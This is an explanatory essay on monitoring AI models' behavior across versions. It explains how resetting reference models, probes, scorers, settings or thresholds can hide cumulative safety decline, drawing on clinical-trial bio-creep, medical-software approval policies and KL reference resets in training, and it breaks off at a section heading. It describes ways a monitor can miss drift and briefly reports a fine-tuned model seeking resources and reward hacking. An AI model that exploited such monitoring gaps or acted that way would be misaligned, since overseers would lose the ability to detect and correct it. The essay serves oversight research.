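# Updating Reference Models Without Hiding Behavioral Change

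## What behavioral monitoring compares, and why baselines are reset

Behavioral monitoring of an AI model checks whether a new version still behaves like an earlier one, called the reference model. A developer or an outside auditor puts the same questions to both versions, scores the answers by the same rule, and compares the scores. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need these checks because their developers keep changing them after release, and a change made for one purpose can alter unrelated behavior. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model further on subtly harmful medical advice and found it more inclined to seek resources and access for itself.

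The standard of comparison eventually has to change too, because the old reference model goes out of service, the questions become too easy, or the developer decides that the old behavior was wrong. Replacing the standard is called a baseline reset. A reset is often right, but it can let an unwanted change go unrecorded, because nobody still compares the new model with the version that would have shown it. No established field studies this problem under its own name. Medicine has long experience with a similar one, changes to a clinical trial's plan after the trial has begun. Some of the evidence therefore concerns AI models directly, and some comes from clinical research and has to be applied to AI with care.

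### The parts of a monitor

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for example, publishes a harmless response rate with its new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a published account of how the company tested the model, defines this rate as the share of harmful prompts to which the model's response did not facilitate the requested harm.

The probes are prompts covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. The scorer is the person, program or, very often now, other AI model that grades the answers. Grading involves judgment. Anthropic grades this test conservatively and counted some replies that discouraged drug use as failures because they also gave procedural detail. The settings are everything else about how the model runs, such as whether it reasons step by step before answering and whether a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) precedes the conversation.

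Claude Fable 5 is the natural reference model for Fable 5.1. An auditor needs it as a snapshot, an identifier for one fixed version. Providers also offer aliases, which they can later point to a different version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects behavior without public disclosure. Such an update can shift a baseline tied to an alias without anyone deciding to reset it.

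The baseline is the stored result. For Fable 5, it is 96.94%, measured without a system prompt on the API, the interface programmers use to access the model. Suppose an auditor sets the alarm threshold at a fall of two percentage points. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% under the same conditions, a fall of 2.27 points, which would trigger the alarm.

A threshold also has to be larger than the noise, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. Kaplan gave each model every probe twice, and any difference between an unchanged model's two answers is noise. With his 35 harmful requests, the smallest change he could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points, depending on the models compared, so a two-point threshold on that set would have triggered alarms more or less at random.

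### Reasons for a reset

Baselines are most often reset because a new model generation arrives. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which lists the company's system cards, has two entries for October 2026 updates to a single model, GPT-6 Luna. At that pace, any reference model is soon several versions old. The developer then has to specify which earlier model to compare against. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) states that there is no GPT-5.4 Instant and that the main comparison model is GPT-5.3 Instant.

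Tests also become less informative when they are saturated, meaning that nearly every model passes nearly every item. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.00 for harmful requests in chat. That test can't record an improvement, and it may miss a modest loss of caution if its questions are easy. The same model had a violation rate of 0.30 on AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for models that act as agents. OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5 that its standard test of disallowed content "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes", and it has since reported results on harder conversations built around cases that its existing models were getting wrong. Misuse also changes, so Anthropic updated its probes on tracking and surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with new threats.

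Developers sometimes improve a scorer. HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, can reward long answers because they have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria, so OpenAI now adjusts the scores for length. A scorer can also change without the developer choosing to change it. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for search and recommendation, warns that when a developer uses a commercial endpoint for grading, the provider may replace the AI model that does the grading without notice.

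The errors that need correcting are usually small. For example, a dated entry in the change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 changes one benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6% and shows both figures.

The hardest reason to handle is a deliberate change in what the developer wants. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from flat refusals toward "safe-completions", answers that help as far as the safety rules allow. A monitor that counts refusals would record this intended improvement as a decline. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports a blunter change, in which Anthropic cut the model's blocks on biology questions by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Anthropic still barred dual-use work such as virology. Every later version would look lax if compared with the old baseline.

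### How a reset can make a shift vanish

The two-point alarm went off because the auditor compared Fable 5.1 with Fable 5. It would not have gone off if the auditor had used Claude Opus 5, the release just before Fable 5.1, which scored 96.34%. The fall from that score is 1.67 points. Anthropic's September table includes both earlier models, so a reader can make either comparison. Comparing Fable 5.1 with Claude Opus 4.8 is harder because the table omits Opus 4.8, whose score of 97.46% appears in the card Anthropic published for Opus 5 in July.

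OpenAI's figures on sexual content involving minors show the same thing over a longer run. The share of acceptable responses fell from 0.924 to 0.908, 0.845 and 0.810 across four successive Instant models. OpenAI tested for statistical significance only against the previous model, and the last drop was not significant. The cumulative drop from the first model to the last is 0.114, more than three times the final step's 0.035. Clinical trial statisticians call a long run of small accepted losses bio-creep. The figures for older models can also shift, because OpenAI takes them from the latest versions of those models, not the versions it launched.

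Choosing a different reference can be sound. The model that Kaplan trained on harmful advice refused 62.3% of harmful requests, which is 24.8 percentage points below the unmodified model and 16.3 points below a copy trained on correct advice. Kaplan used the second comparison to isolate the effect of the harmful content. But if a company replaced the unmodified model with the one trained on harmful advice, the refusal rate would fall by the full 24.8 points.

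New probes break the series more completely. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced its conversations about influence operations with a broader set and graded partial help as harmful under updated criteria, so scores from the retired set cannot be compared with scores from the new one. Merging categories can hide changes, because a loss in one can offset a gain in another. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, the overall score across seven kinds of behavior fell by 2.6 points, within the noise, while the score for declining self-interested options fell by about 18 points.

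The test settings can hide just as much. On the API, Fable 5.1 scores 2.27 points below Fable 5. On claude.ai, the consumer product, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, the two models score 99.53% and 99.54%. Both comparisons are accurate, but a company that reported only the second would leave out the drop. In a starker case from Kaplan's experiments, a model whose training data was three-quarters harmful looked unchanged on self-interest when it reasoned before answering, but was 30 points worse with reasoning switched off.

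*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, whose service passes some flagged questions to Opus 4.8. One set included those fallback answers, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. An auditor who switched scoring rules between versions could report a change when the model had not changed, or hide a real one.

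The threshold is the simplest part to change. Raise it from two points to three and Fable 5.1 passes against any of these references.

### Recalibrating the instrument or accepting the change

There are two kinds of reset, and they look alike in a table of results. In a recalibration, the developer corrects the probes, scorer, settings or threshold used to measure behavior. In an acceptance, the developer leaves these unchanged and declares the model's new behavior acceptable. Problems arise when a developer records an acceptance as a recalibration.

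A little notation helps. Write *s*(*M*, *I*) for the score of model *M* on instrument *I*. If a developer replaces both at once, the published difference splits into two parts:

$$s(B,\text{new}) - s(A,\text{old}) = [s(B,\text{new}) - s(A,\text{new})] + [s(A,\text{new}) - s(A,\text{old})]$$

The first bracket is the change in the model, and the second is the change in the instrument. Separating them requires *s*(*A*, new), the old model's score under the new method. A bridging run provides this score by applying both methods to both models.

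HealthBench shows why the old scoring method should also be applied to the new model. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 2.9 points lower than GPT-5.1 Instant before the length adjustment (47.9 against 50.8), but both scored 49.6 after it. The adjustment is probably not hiding a real decline, or not mainly. The later model's answers were about a fifth shorter, and OpenAI estimated the adjustment by running several models at different levels of verbosity, so the correction does not depend on the result of the one model it helps. OpenAI also rescored the older models and published both sets of figures, so a reader who thinks the longer answers really were better can still see the 2.9-point difference.

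Resetting a threshold also requires independent grounds. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies detectors that read a model's internal activity and raise an alarm above a fixed threshold. After a model update, that threshold can produce the wrong rate of false alarms. Resetting it on stored or fresh examples known to be harmless restores the intended rate. This is true recalibration, because any alarm on a harmless example is false by definition. Resetting it on live traffic is riskier, because if the traffic contains more attacks than before, or an attacker has planted examples in it, the reset counts them as normal.

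Some published changes are hard to classify. Fable 5's harmless response rate on claude.ai was 98.51% in Anthropic's July card and 99.54% in the September card, about two-thirds fewer failures for a model with the same name. Anthropic attributes such differences to "routine evaluation updates", but Fable 5's API score is identical in the two cards, and new probes or a new grader would probably have changed that score too. A changed system prompt on claude.ai would fit the pattern better, and it would be a change in the product people use rather than in the evaluation. The published figures are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

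An accepted change needs a different kind of entry, one that records what changed, by how much, and why the developer wanted it. The new baseline should cover only what the developer meant to change. The loosening on biology justifies a new baseline for biology questions, but resetting the refusal rate for every subject would also make any unplanned loosening elsewhere part of the baseline. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discloses a related decision in a separate section on the thresholds for dangerous capabilities that the company has updated since its previous report.

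### The vocabulary of clinical trials

Clinical researchers have terms for most of this. A trial compares a treatment with an alternative, usually by assigning patients to one or the other at random. Before it starts, the researchers write a protocol, a plan of what they will do and measure. It names a primary outcome, which is the main basis for judging the treatment, and secondary outcomes, which count for less. The researchers enter these in a registry, a public database that dates each entry and may keep earlier versions. In many trials, patients and researchers do not know who is receiving which treatment, and unblinding is when they find out. After that, anyone who changes the plan may be choosing an outcome because its result was good.

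| Term | In a trial | In monitoring a model |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Plan written before the trial starts | Written plan naming the probes, scorer, settings, reference model and threshold |
| Primary outcome | Measure on which the verdict mainly rests | Behavior whose decline would stop a release |
| Secondary outcome | Other measures named in advance | Other behaviors under watch |
| Registry | Public, dated record of the plan | Public, dated record of baselines |
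| Protocol amendment | Documented change to an approved plan | Declared baseline reset |
| Unblinding | Researchers learn who received what | Developer sees the new model's scores |
| Outcome switching | Reporting outcomes other than those specified, without saying so | Undeclared change of probes, scorer or reference model |

The words "without saying so" are essential to the last row. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 published trials against their original plans. When a report openly declared a changed outcome, the study counted it as correct, because there are often valid reasons for such changes. It did not judge whether the stated reasons were good. The same standard suits baseline resets. The fault is in failing to disclose a reset, and outsiders can at least dispute one that is declared.

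### Where the comparison fails

Researchers running a clinical trial choose a comparator once, collect the data and publish an answer. Monitoring a line of models has no final analysis, so resets accumulate, and a monitoring plan needs to include a rule for choosing each future reference model as well as the name of the first. The idea of unblinding also applies less well to models, because developers look at scores throughout training. They can choose a reference model without knowing the new version's probe results only if they do so before first running the probes on it.

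A trial also has a narrower focus than behavioral monitoring. The trials that Goldacre and colleagues examined had on average 1.4 primary and 12.2 secondary outcomes, whereas Anthropic's harmless response rate alone spans 112 combinations of policy area and language. If an auditor tested each combination at the usual 5% level, five or six would raise an alarm by chance even if nothing had changed. Averaging them avoids these false alarms but can hide real changes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a case in which one component of a model's bias halved while a related component did not change. An update may also reduce invented facts but increase refusals, as *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) notes, and no single primary outcome can show whether that is progress.

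Then there is the matter of direction. Everyone in a heart trial agrees that fewer deaths are better. Fewer refusals may mean that a developer has fixed an annoyance or that a safeguard has worn away. *RADE* (2026) proposes a statistic that takes no side, the probability that two consecutive versions treat the same request differently:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)]$$

Here *g* is the type of outcome, such as answering or refusing, and *x* is a request. If 50 of 1,000 requests change from refusal to answer and another 50 change from answer to refusal, the refusal rate stays the same, but *D* is 0.10. A value above zero is not in itself a failure, but the comparison identifies the 100 requests for an auditor to read. *D* does not detect changes in an answer's content when the outcome type stays the same, so correctness needs separate scoring.

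An auditor can put new questions to an old AI model, if someone has kept it, and can regrade its old answers with a better scorer, whereas nobody can treat the same patients again from the start. Kaplan advises keeping every reply so that it can be regraded. The model's name alone may not be enough for a rerun. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports drift under an identifier that the provider documents as fixed, and recommends recording the collection date along with the identifier.

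## Theory: how small accepted changes add up

Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests, and its developer accepts any update that lowers this rate by less than one percentage point from the previous version. Assume for now that there is no sampling noise, so the developer knows each rate exactly. If every update lowers the rate by 0.8 points, the first brings it to 97.2%, the second to 96.4%, and the tenth to 90%. Every update met the developer's rule, but the model now complies with one harmful request in ten, up from one in fifty.

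The developer checked ten step changes, which are the differences between each version and the one before it. Nobody checked the cumulative change, which is the difference from the original reference. The original reference is the first fully evaluated version, kept unchanged for comparison. A limit of two points on cumulative change would have stopped the third update, which took the total loss to 2.4 points. This check needs no new data if the probes and scorer have stayed the same, because the developer only has to compare each new score with the original reference's 98% as well as with the previous score.

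An eight-point loss might be worth accepting if the updates made the model much more useful. But under the step rule, nobody has to decide whether it is, because each decision is about a loss of only 0.8 points.

### Small steps are harder to detect

Real scores are noisy, and noise makes the step rule weaker still. Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from a refusal rate of *p*₁ to *p*₂, and tolerates a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The usual formula for the number of independent prompts to put to each model is

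$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the two-sided 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection, called power. To detect the fall from 98% to 97.2% after one update, the auditor needs about 5,700 prompts per model. Detecting the fall to 95.6% after three updates takes about 840, and detecting the total fall after all ten takes about 135. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so detecting a third of the change would take nine times as many prompts if nothing else varied. Here it takes about seven times as many, because scores vary less from sample to sample when the rate is closer to 100%.

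An auditor with 840 prompts would therefore notice a single 0.8-point step less than one time in five. With Kaplan's 35 harmful requests, even the full eight-point fall would be too small to detect reliably.

This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. Five rewordings of one request give an auditor less information than five different requests. The auditor can use fewer prompts by giving both models the same ones and comparing the answers pair by pair. If 1% of prompts change from refusal to compliance and 0.2% change the other way, about 1,500 prompts are enough to detect the net fall of 0.8 points. Even with pairing, detecting a small step takes more prompts than detecting a large cumulative change.

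### Bio-creep in drug trials

Failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that no difference exists, especially in a small test. Medical researchers deal with this by reversing the burden of proof, as *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) describes. They first choose a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept in return for a benefit such as lower cost or fewer side effects. They then assume that the new treatment is worse by at least that much, and drop the assumption only if the confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data, lies entirely on the acceptable side of the margin.

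A non-inferiority test improves on the simple rule. With a margin of one point and 5,700 prompts per model, an unchanged model would pass about 97% of the time, and a model that is 0.8 points worse would pass only about 10% of the time. But with 50,000 prompts the worse model would pass slightly more than half the time, and with unlimited data it would always pass, because 0.8 points is inside the margin. A developer who tried ten updates, each 0.8 points worse and tested on 5,700 fresh prompts, would also have about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one through.

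Bio-creep starts when a slightly worse treatment passes a trial and becomes the comparator in the next one. Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026), in *A victim of its own progress*, discuss this danger for a recent family of similar migraine drugs. If drug B is non-inferior to drug A, and drug C is non-inferior to drug B, doctors may assume that C keeps most of the benefit that A once showed against a placebo, even though no trial has tested that. Lev and colleagues recommend basing the margin at least partly on the original placebo-controlled results, not just on the comparator's latest trial. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is to keep the original reference in use.

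Poor testing makes small losses add up faster. Mo and colleagues follow a chain of four treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard of care. If all patients take their assigned treatment, the first has a 2% chance of acceptance. If 30% of each group switch to the other group's treatment, the two groups look more alike, and even the fourth treatment has a 7% chance of becoming the new standard. A similar dilution can occur with AI models. If two versions both hand flagged questions to the same fallback model, as Fable 5 does with some questions, their overall scores will differ less than the versions do. Easy probes have the same effect. Mo and colleagues give the example of adults in malarial regions, who often recover without help, so a useless drug can look excellent.

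In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) tried to measure how much protection the margins used in actual trials give. They collected 174 non-inferiority trials, 62 from two public registries and 112 from four leading medical journals. For each trial they estimated the "likelihood of degradation", the probability that a treatment is truly worse than its comparator given that the trial has declared it non-inferior.

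Nobody knows the true effects, so Gladstone and Vach simulated them. For each real trial, they drew 10,000 possible true effects from a normal distribution, simulated a trial of the same size for each, and kept the trials in which the new treatment passed. The likelihood of degradation is the share of these passes in which the new treatment was actually worse. Its median across the 174 trials was 56%, and the middle half of the trials ranged from 45% to 62%. The likelihood was high in large part because the margins were wide. In trials with a yes-or-no outcome, the standard treatment succeeded in 82% of patients on average, and the median margin allowed ten percentage points fewer successes.

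The 56% depends heavily on Gladstone and Vach's unmeasured assumption that 69% of new treatments entering such trials are worse than the standard. Under that assumption, testing lowered the average share of worse treatments from 69% to 52%. When only half of new treatments were assumed to be worse, testing lowered the share from 50% to 36%. Gladstone and Vach concede that the evidence may favor this milder case. When they kept the 69% but made the true effects larger or smaller, the median moved to 49% or 62%. "Worse" here includes treatments that are only trivially worse. The study therefore shows that common margins let many inferior treatments through under plausible conditions, but not that medicine is getting worse.

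There is some evidence that it isn't. In *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011), from the same research group, obtained results for 63 completed trials in a public registry and found that the new treatments were on average slightly better than their comparators. They concluded that bio-creep was not imminent, "at least on average". An average over all of medicine can still hide a decline in one field, though, and Gladstone and Vach found that the median likelihood of degradation varied widely, from 40% in oncology to 63% in psychiatry and in diabetes. The median was also lower where the outcome was death (41% against 58%), which suggests that researchers choose stricter margins when more is at stake.

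The reasoning applies to AI, but none of these percentages do. How much a margin protects depends on both the test and what developers submit for testing. A developer would need to know what share of its own proposed updates worsen the behavior in question, which it could estimate by rerunning old versions on current probes.

### Approval policies for medical software

A software company can produce a chain of successors in months, while drug companies need years. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, studied what happens when a regulator lets software that diagnoses disease update itself under rules fixed in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed planning updates this way in 2019 but had not specified the statistical rules.

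They judge a diagnostic program by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. For a chatbot, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones would be a comparable pair. An update from model *f* to model *f′* is acceptable if

$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f) - \epsilon_k \ \text{ for every } k, \quad\text{and}\quad m_k(f') > m_k(f) \ \text{ for at least one } k$$

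where *m*ₖ is the model's performance on measure *k* and *ε*ₖ is the margin for that measure. In words, the new model must be better at something and must not be worse at anything by more than the margin.

Even if every update in a chain meets the definition, the final version may not meet it when compared with the original. For example, a model might start with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, with a margin of five points. The first update lowers sensitivity to 77.5% and raises specificity to 81.25%, which is acceptable. The second raises sensitivity to 78.75% and lowers specificity to 78.75%, which is also acceptable. The model is now worse than the original on both measures, so the regulator would have rejected it if the company had proposed it as a direct replacement.

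Feng and colleagues compared six policies. At the extremes, the regulator approves every update under Blind and none under Fixed. Under Reset, a proposed model must show in a test at the 5% level that it is acceptable relative to the last approved model, so each approval also resets the baseline. Under Baseline, the comparison is always with the first model, the original reference.

The other two policies limit the number of mistakes over time. A bad approval is one in which the new model is unacceptable relative to any earlier approved model, however old. BAC, short for bad approval count, limits the expected number of bad approvals in a recent window. BABR, for bad approval and benchmark ratios, is more lenient toward a company whose software keeps improving. It gives the title of benchmark to an approved model that has been clearly better than the previous benchmark in testing, and limits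 the ratio

$$\frac{E[\text{bad approvals in the window}]}{E[1 + \text{new benchmarks in the window}]}$$

where *E* means the expected value. A second ratio, with wrongly named benchmarks on top, limits mistakes in awarding the title. Feng and colleagues put benchmarks in the denominator, not approvals, because a company could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two equally acceptable models. In the simulations both policies used a window of 15 time steps and a limit of 0.2.

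BAC and BABR both rely on two methods from clinical statistics. The first, alpha-spending, handles repeated looks at the data. Patient results arrive in batches, and each look gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck. Alpha is the permitted risk of such a false pass, and the regulator divides it among the looks according to a schedule fixed beforehand. BAC and BABR also track this risk across proposals. Each new proposal uses up part of the allowance, which becomes available again when that proposal leaves the window. Under BABR, a new benchmark adds to the allowance.

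Gate-keeping deals with the growing number of earlier models. The regulator compares the candidate with them one at a time, from oldest to newest, and rejects it at the first failure. Each comparison can use the full permitted risk, because a bad candidate can be accepted only if it passes, by luck, the first comparison it should fail. Later comparisons can't increase its chance of being accepted.

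Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with a five-point margin on both measures. The settings and scores here come from the preprint, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), which has the same title. Each cell in the table gives specificity, then sensitivity, in percent.

| Policy | Steady decline, final model | Rise and fall, final model | Growing data, average over the run | Large gains, average over the run |
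|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.7 / 78.8 | 69.7 / 69.7 | 68.8 / 57.4 | 68.2 / 68.2 |
| Blind | No better than chance | 71.2 / 71.1 | 92.8 / 92.2 | 79.0 / 79.0 |
| Reset | 71.9 / 71.5 | 80.1 / 80.1 | 87.9 / 84.0 | 77.0 / 77.1 |
| Baseline | 77.8 / 77.9 | 74.9 / 74.9 | 88.4 / 84.5 | 77.8 / 77.9 |
| BAC | 78.1 / 77.8 | 79.9 / 79.9 | 85.8 / 82.5 | 75.3 / 75.3 |
| BABR | 78.2 / 77.7 | 79.9 / 79.9 | 85.8 / 82.5 | 75.7 / 75.7 |

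**Steady decline.** This simulation repeats the pattern in the 80% example. Over 200 time steps, each proposed model is 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure gets worse. The first test uses 200 new patient records, and each later test uses ten more than the one before. Under Reset, the regulator approved almost nine updates on average, and the final model was about seven points worse than the first on both measures, a larger loss than the margin allows in one step. Each proposed model was acceptable relative to its predecessor, so these approvals were mostly not statistical errors, and a more accurate test would have approved more of them. Under BAC and BABR, which compare proposals with older models, the regulator approved about one update and the loss stayed near one point. Baseline did about as well.

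In the rise-and-fall scenario, the proposed models improve for 15 steps and then alternate between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement, for 100 steps in all, with 200 new records per step. Comparison with the first model fails here because that model scored only about 70%. Once the approved model had reached about 80%, a weaker successor could lose much of that gain and still beat the original. The final score under Baseline was about 75%, and at the worst point there were on average more than six bad approvals in a single window. Reset did slightly better than BAC and BABR, because comparison with the latest model protects recent gains and because Reset allows each test a higher risk of error. Reset is dangerous when the proposals tend to get slowly worse, but this result shows that it isn't always a bad policy.

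**Growing data.** The company starts with 20 records and retrains the same statistical model at each of 40 steps, adding five records each time. Every policy that allowed updates ended with a model scoring above 95% on both measures, but the cautious policies took longer to get there. Over the whole run, BAC and BABR averaged 2.1 points lower than Reset on specificity and 1.5 points lower on sensitivity. They averaged seven and almost ten points lower than approving everything. In medicine, that delay means patients are misdiagnosed by software the company could already have replaced.

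In the large-gains case, each proposal is four points better than the approved model on both measures, over 20 steps with 650 new records per step. Feng and colleagues designed this case to be hard on the cautious policies, since waiting brings no larger improvement. BABR averaged 1.3 points less than Reset. Feng and colleagues also state that the final models under these two policies differed by 4%, but the preprint's results table shows both at 80.2%, so the 1.3-point average loss from delay is the safer figure. BABR did slightly better than BAC because steady progress increased its allowance.

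**Time trends.** In the last simulation, the proposed models are worse on average than the current one. Performance rises and falls in a regular wave over 100 steps, with 300 new records per step. If all models rise and fall together, BAC still works, with at most 0.02 bad approvals. If they rise and fall at different times, a bad model can look better during its test. The final model under BAC then scored about 63%, compared with 77% for a company that never updated. BABR gave similar results. A fixed set of probes protects an AI auditor from much of this because the questions don't change between versions, but an auditor who compares models on live traffic lacks that protection.

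### Why error control cannot run forever

The results for BAC and BABR are encouraging, but Feng and colleagues doubt that an automatic policy can keep control indefinitely. If the regulator wants a fixed limit on mistakes over the whole life of a product, each test permanently uses up some of the allowed risk. Sharing a 5% risk equally among 100 updates leaves 0.05% for each, and each test then needs almost three times as much data for the same power. If updates continue without end, the shares have to shrink toward zero, and eventually even excellent updates fail the test.

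A window avoids this because old proposals expire. Under BAC, proposals from more than 15 steps ago no longer count against the allowance, but the guarantee covers only the window. Over 200 steps, a limit of 0.2 bad approvals per window allows two or three in total. A longer window would be stricter and slower.

Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts do a comprehensive review every couple of years and that an automatic policy handle the updates in between. This seems sensible for AI models too, though two years would be far too long for a product that changes every few weeks. The simulations are also limited to programs with two performance measures, a correct answer for every patient, and an agreed direction of improvement. They do assume that the company can see past results and adapt its proposals to them, which is realistic for AI developers and makes creep more likely.

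### A limit on each step does not limit the total

The general problem does not depend on any particular test. Let *d*(*A*, *B*) be some measure of the distance between the behavior of two models. For any ordinary distance, the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour. If each update moves the model by at most *δ*, then after *T* updates

$$d(M_0, M_T) \le d(M_0, M_1) + d(M_1, M_2) + \dots + d(M_{T-1}, M_T) \le T\delta$$

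The only limit on the total change is *Tδ*, which rises with every release. The model reaches this limit if all the steps go in the same direction, but the total is usually much smaller if they go up and down at random. Ten steps of 0.8 points would move the refusal rate eight points in the first case and typically about 2.5 points in the second. The danger therefore depends on whether something keeps pushing the model in the same direction, which often happens. For example, a developer that receives many complaints about refusals and few about excessive compliance will tend to make each version a little more permissive.

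The developer could try to fix this by lowering the limit for each step. To keep the total fall within two points over ten updates, the limit would have to be 0.2 points per update. Detecting a 0.2-point fall from 98% would take about 81,000 prompts per model at the power used earlier, while detecting a two-point fall by comparing the newest model directly with the original takes about 1,100 prompts per model.

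A limit on distance from the original reference can still allow a large change in a single update. If a model may be up to two points above or below the original, one update can move it by four points without breaking the limit. The Baseline policy had a similar problem because it put no limit on how much of an earlier improvement a company could reverse. Step comparisons detect such jumps and identify the update responsible, so an update procedure needs both kinds of comparison.

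### A drift statistic that compares neighbors

*D*, the rate of disagreement between consecutive versions in *RADE*, is a distance in this sense. Suppose the published *D* is 0.008 at each of ten updates. Very different histories could produce those values. Each update could switch a new 0.8% of requests from refusal to compliance, so that the final version differs from the original on 8% of requests. Alternatively, the same 0.8% of requests could switch to compliance at one update and back to refusal at the next, so that the final version matches the original exactly.

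*RADE* also recommends testing every update on a persistent regression set, a collection of requests that stays the same from version to version. A developer who stores the original model's outcomes on that set can measure accumulated change by calculating *D* between the first version and the latest, without running the original model again. *RADE* defines *D* only for neighboring versions, but the same formula works for any two.

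### Reference resets in training

Some AI developers already replace reference models automatically, during training itself. In reinforcement learning, a language model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to give answers that score well. To stop it from changing too much, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy, called the reference policy. The training objective is then

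$$J(\pi) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where *J* is the average reward of the model *π*, *D*ₖₗ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those of the reference, and a smaller *η* makes the penalty stronger. In a reference reset, the developer replaces *π*ref with the current model and carries on. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the training of a well-known Chinese reasoning model, reports doing this every 400 steps in one experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model.

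There are good reasons to reset the reference. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyze the practice mathematically in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, and name ProRL, a training method from 2025, as another that uses it. They prove that with a fixed reference, or none, a basic training algorithm can make the best answers extremely rare even while the average reward rises, after which learning almost stops. In their example, the original model needs at most six attempts on average to find a best answer, yet training can take exponentially many steps. With resets, the developer can keep each stage short and easy by applying a strong penalty, and still reach the highest reward over several stages. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resets also improved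 training on a summarization task by leading the model to answers that the reward system scored more accurately.

But Huang and colleagues' result depends on the same drift that a monitor has to guard against. The penalty keeps the model close to each new reference but deliberately does not limit its total distance from the first, and the model ends up far from where it started. This is harmless if the reward captures everything the developer cares about. If the reward misses something, such as caution with harmful requests, nothing in the later stages pulls the model back toward the original.

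KL divergence can also understate accumulated change more badly than an ordinary distance would. It does not obey the triangle inequality, so the divergence from start to end can exceed the sum of the steps. The divergence between two bell curves with a standard deviation of one is half the square of the distance between their centers. Ten equal steps in one direction, each with a divergence of 0.01, add up to 0.1, but the divergence between the first curve and the last is 1.0.

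*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, describes a related failure called reference drift. The reward climbs, so the run looks successful, but the model keeps diverging from the frozen reference and its results on separate test questions get worse, typically between steps 100 and 300. The guide warns that "refreshing changes what KL means" and weakens the tie to the original model. According to the guide, resets about every 100 steps are safe only for algorithms designed around a moving reference. For other algorithms, it recommends a fixed reference with a stronger penalty or an earlier stop.

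A reset makes the reference identical to the current model, so the measured divergence falls to zero even though the model's behavior has not changed. A developer can keep the benefit of resets and still track the total change by also recording the divergence from the starting model throughout the run.

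## Audits of trial registries and protocol amendments

Small accepted changes add up unnoticed when nobody compares the latest version with the original standard. Nobody seems to have counted how often AI companies replace their baselines. Medical researchers have counted similar changes in clinical trials since the 2000s, because a registry shows outsiders what a research team planned to measure before its trial began. The rates at AI companies could be higher or lower than those in medicine, but the ways a change can escape notice apply more generally.

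### How an audit works

An auditor first finds the primary outcome that the researchers registered before the trial began, then compares it with later versions of the registry entry and with the published paper. The auditor must classify each difference to separate harmless changes, such as corrected typing errors, from those that may be harmful, such as a new primary outcome.

Discrepancies between a trial's registry entry and its published paper can be hard to classify. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a review of 89 audits of such discrepancies, describes an eye trial as an example. The registry entry listed visual acuity at six months as the primary outcome, but the paper reported how many people had developed myopia within three years. The auditors classified this as a change of timing, although the measure had also changed,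 from visual acuity to new cases of myopia.

Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, classified changes as major or minor. A change was major if a trial's researchers added or dropped a primary outcome, demoted one to secondary, or promoted a secondary outcome to primary. It was minor if the outcome stayed but its details changed, such as a follow-up at 48 hours in place of 24, or "seizure rate" becoming "seizure rate as recorded by family members". They ignored typing errors and changes to the statistical analysis, such as which patients to count or how to treat missing data.

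That last exclusion matters for anyone who wants to use the method to monitor an AI model. The nearest equivalents there are the scoring rule and the treatment of failed or missing answers, and a developer can hide a decline by changing either. The label "minor" can also be misleading. A change of test settings would probably count as minor under this scheme, but a different setting was enough to hide Fable 5.1's decline.

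### The version an auditor compares

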